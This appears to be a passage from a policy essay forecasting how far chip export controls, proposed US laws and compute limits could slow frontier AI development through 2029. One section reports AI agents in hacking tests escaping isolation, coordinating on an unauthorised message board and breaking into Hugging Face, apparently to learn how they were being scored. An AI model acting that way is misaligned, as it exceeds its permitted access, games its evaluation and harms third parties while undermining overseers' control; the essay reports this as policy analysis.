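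| Qwen3-235B Thinking | Alibaba | July 2025 | 144.8 | 4 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot | November 2025 | 146.1 | 6 |
| Kimi K2.6 | Moonshot | April 2026 | 151.0 | 8 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | July 2026 | 157.3 | 5 |

These lags measure distance from a trend line, not from individual American models, so they are not directly comparable with the seven-month average in the previous section. They are also uncertain by about two months either way.

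Chinese developers came close to the frontier more than two years after the controls began, fell behind during 2025, and then partly caught up. It is hard to tell how much the controls affected this, because without them Chinese companies might have stayed two months behind, or even taken the lead. The controls also had gaps, since Chinese developers could use smuggled chips, rent American chips in other countries, and distil American models.

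A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to close the rental gap. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the aim is to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round existing restrictions. Exporters now need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China.

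Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide to the rule, gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance. This measure multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with. An H100 is rated at about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H100s, or about 0.05% of the capacity of the largest known AI data centre. The rule adds together the chips in linked data centres, so an operator can't avoid it just by spreading a Chinese customer's work across several buildings.

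Exporters also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, with an exception for many American companies there. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. The same rule formally removed most of the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which would have set up worldwide chip licensing and controlled some model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The government had already said it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, so removing most of it probably has little practical effect.

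It is too early to measure the new rule's effect, but the companies expect delays. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), citing unnamed sources, reports that Moonshot usually leaves six months between major releases and expects that gap to grow to a year or more if it loses all access to overseas computing power.

Moonshot's best score rose by about 17 points in the year to July 2026. If each release brought the same improvement but took twice as long, the company would gain about 8 points a year while the frontier gained 14. After one year, its lag would have grown from five months to about ten. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) gives a similar estimate, a possible lag of up to nine months. The real effect could be smaller, because a company with twice as long between releases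 might improve each model more.

The delays also have causes other than rules. Another Chinese company, Z.AI, missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5. One source told The Business Times that this was partly because OpenAI and Anthropic had become better at preventing distillation. The new rule could push the release into 2027. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* also describes pressure from the US government and American rivals. If Chinese models fall further behind next year, it will be hard to tell how much of the change the rule caused.

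Slowing Chinese developers does not slow frontier AI development, and could help American developers slightly. Asian data centres are looking for American customers to replace Chinese ones, and the price of renting an Nvidia B300 chip fell by 7% between the end of October and late November. A larger American lead might also make limits on American developers easier to accept, since they could slow down for longer before a Chinese company caught up.

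### Which measures could limit the pace of development

Most current measures concern what companies do with a finished model. Few could directly limit how quickly they build the next one.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | What it could slow |
|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Voluntary; auditors due by 31 December | Very little |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Proposed in Congress | Release of models the government blocks |
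| MONITOR Act | Proposed in Congress | Release of all advanced models |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Release, and possibly development |
| EU AI Act | In force, in stages | Mainly release in Europe |
| US chip export controls | In force; tightened in November | Development in China |
| Limits on data centres | In force in some places | Growth of compute, if they spread |
| San Francisco lawsuit | Filed in November | Development, if the court orders a halt |

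Under the accord, six companies have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Reuters (December 2026) reports that minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later. Auditors may find problems that take time to fix, but the companies can continue training during an audit, and the accord is voluntary.

The three proposals in Congress are stronger. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish tests for advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). The FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. The MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model, which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does.

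Requiring approval delays each model but doesn't necessarily slow progress. If every model waits three months for approval while its developer trains the next one, each model reaches the public three months late, but the time between models stays the same. The delay would grow only if the regulator fell behind or developers had to cut research because they earned less. If AI companies reacted as drug companies do in Budish and colleagues' rough estimates, a three-month wait would reduce research spending by about 2 to 6%.

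Only the SAFE AI Act addresses the pace of development directly. It would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow, place government evaluators inside AI companies, and make developers liable for certain harms their models cause. Most of these measures would take effect 18 months after the bill became law. The draft has only one Republican backer.

The EU AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks. These duties began in August 2025, and a year later the European Commission gained the power to fine companies that break them. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing separate rules on high-risk uses, such as hiring, by up to 16 months. The Act doesn't cap training compute, and a company that found these duties too costly could release a model outside the EU first.

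Limits on data centres could matter more, because they affect the supply of compute. Some American towns and counties have paused new construction, and Senator Bernie Sanders called for a national moratorium in December 2025. A local ban mostly moves construction elsewhere. Since large sites take about two years to build, even a national moratorium passed in 2027 would have most of its effect from 2029 onward.

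Public Citizen and other nonprofits want the broadest restriction. Claims Journal (November 2026) reports that they are asking a court to block five companies from further developing the most advanced models, under California's laws against unfair business practices. A general halt seems very unlikely, because a judge would have to apply a consumer-protection law to an entire line of research.

### Whether the Hugging Face break-in was a warning shot

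In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The attack seems to have been aimed mainly at finding out how OpenAI was scoring the test. Over the next two months, Anthropic, Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests.

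OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot". If it was one, proposals after it should be stricter than those before. In early June, Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, had published a draft that would have overridden state AI laws for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. On 23 July, Obernolte introduced the original FRONTIER Act, with Trahan as a cosponsor. It would have required audits and incident reports, but still set uniform national standards to avoid differing state laws, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

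By December, all three leading proposals, including Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, left stronger state laws in place. Hashim and colleagues call this "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable". Politicians had also become more impatient. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) describes how Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, pressed in mid-September for a vote on their AI bill. The next day, Trahan made a similar demand in the House (*Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately*, 2026).

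So far politicians have changed what they propose, but no new federal law has passed. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the eleven had reached the House floor by 17 September. The White House accord followed at the end of that month, but it is voluntary. In November, California sued OpenAI over the break-in, and a large penalty could make companies more careful about testing even if Congress does nothing.

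The break-in was also not the only cause of the change. The other companies' incidents, the November elections and rapid progress in AI would have increased the pressure anyway. Officials had suspended Fable 5 a month before the break-in, so they were already willing to act. Similarly, American reactor costs had begun to rise about ten years before the Three Mile Island accident.

Capital spending by the largest technology firms also kept growing quickly despite the incidents, perhaps because AI already had successful products, as antibodies did by 2006.

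### How much a limit on compute would delay AI

A forecaster can extend the formula for a compute freeze to a rule that only slows the growth of compute. With g and s again as the yearly growth factors for compute and software, an advance that would have taken T years will take:

T′ = T · log(g·s) / log(g′·s′)

Here g′ and s′ are the growth rates under the rule. For example, if compute grows fourfold a year and software improves threefold, effective compute grows twelvefold. A rule that cuts compute growth from fourfold to twofold reduces this to sixfold. An advance due in three years then takes about 4.2 years, a delay of 14 months.

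Epoch AI's latest estimates are higher, at about fivefold for compute and tenfold for software. With these estimates, halving the growth of compute reduces effective growth from fiftyfold to twenty-five-fold, and the delay falls to about eight months. A limit on compute has less effect when software improves faster, because compute then accounts for a smaller share of the improvement. Progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index would slow from about 14 points a year to 12, and it would take well over a year to notice the slowdown.

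The delay is longer if software progress also slows when compute is scarce. Let k be the share of software progress that depends on the growth of compute. Then:

log s′ = log s · (1 − k + k · log g′ / log g)

If k is one half, software progress falls from tenfold to about sixfold a year, and the delay doubles to 16 months. If k is 1, the delay is about 27 months. Nobody has measured k, so one half is a guess.

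Evasion shortens the delay. If it lets compute grow 3.5-fold a year instead of the permitted 2.5-fold, and k is still one half, the delay falls from 16 months to seven.

A late start reduces the delay further, because progress continues at full speed until the rule takes effect. If the rule takes effect 18 months from now, it covers only half of the three years, and the delay is about three months. Developers might also hurry to buy chips or finish training runs before then.

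| Assumptions | Time for an advance due in 3 years | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Compute 4-fold, software 3-fold | 4.2 years | 14 months |
| Epoch AI's estimates: 5-fold and 10-fold | 3.6 years | 8 months |
| The same, but software only 2-fold | 4.3 years | 16 months |
| The same, but software 50-fold | 3.4 years | 5 months |
| 5-fold and 10-fold, half of software progress depends on compute | 4.3 years | 16 months |
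| The same, with evasion | 3.6 years | 7 months |
| The same, with evasion and a start after 18 months | 3.3 years | 3 months |

All but the first of these cases assume the same rule and the same current growth of compute, yet the delay ranges from 3 to 16 months. A forecaster who knows only the text of the rule should therefore give a wide range.

### A forecast for the end of 2029

The delay matters only if governments adopt a rule and enforce it, so the expected delay is:

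chance of adoption × chance of enforcement × delay if enforced

Congress's record is a reason to be cautious about expecting adoption. None of eleven bills reached the House floor within a few months of leaving committee. A simple way to estimate a probability from such a short record is to add one success and one failure, which gives a bill a 1 in 13 chance, or about 8%, of reaching the floor in that time. But the estimate covers only those few months, and Congress has two more years before the end of 2028.

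Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, and Transformer (November 2026), a newsletter on AI policy, judged after the elections that strong AI legislation had become much more likely. President Trump would still have to sign it, or Congress would have to override his veto. The President might accept a law requiring approval before release if it resembles what the administration already does, so the chance of such a law passing by the end of 2028 may be about 35%. A limit on the growth of compute or capabilities is much less likely.

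The table applies this method to the most advanced models that would otherwise appear at the end of 2029. Its percentages are rough judgements.

| Measure | Chance of adoption by end of 2028 | Chance of enforcement | Delay if enforced | Expected delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before release, by law | 35% | 70% | 3 months, to release | 0.7 months |
| Another order suspending a frontier model | 60% | 90% | 1 month, to release | 0.5 months |
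| American limit on growth of compute | 10% | 50% | 2 months, to development | 0.1 months |
| Joint limit with China | 3% | 50% | 5 months, to development | 0.1 months |

Officials are more likely to enforce orders about release than limits on compute. They have already shown that they can suspend a model, but to enforce a compute limit, inspectors would need to know what a data centre is doing. The estimate of a one-month delay from a suspension may be too high, since a rival's model could be nearly as good as the suspended one.

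The American limit would delay development by only two months because it would start so late. If Congress passed the SAFE AI Act by the middle of 2027, most of its measures would begin at the end of 2028, leaving one year for them to have an effect. Passing it later would shorten the delay further. The estimate for a joint limit assumes the same starting date and, optimistically, no evasion.

On these figures, governance would delay the release of the best models by a little over a month on average, and their development by less than a week. The most likely outcome is no measurable delay to development. There is perhaps a 3 to 5% chance of a delay longer than six months, mostly from events the table doesn't include, such as an emergency halt after a disaster.

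Legislation looks more important over a longer horizon. If the American limit began at the end of 2028, it would delay an advance due at the end of 2032 by about nine months, assuming that Congress doesn't repeal it and developers continue to evade it to the same extent.

A serious disaster would make rules take effect sooner, as well as change the chance that they are adopted. Anthropic had to comply with the June order on the day it arrived. If the US government issued an emergency order limiting compute growth at the start of 2027, the delay by the end of 2029 would be about seven months instead of two, even with the same evasion.
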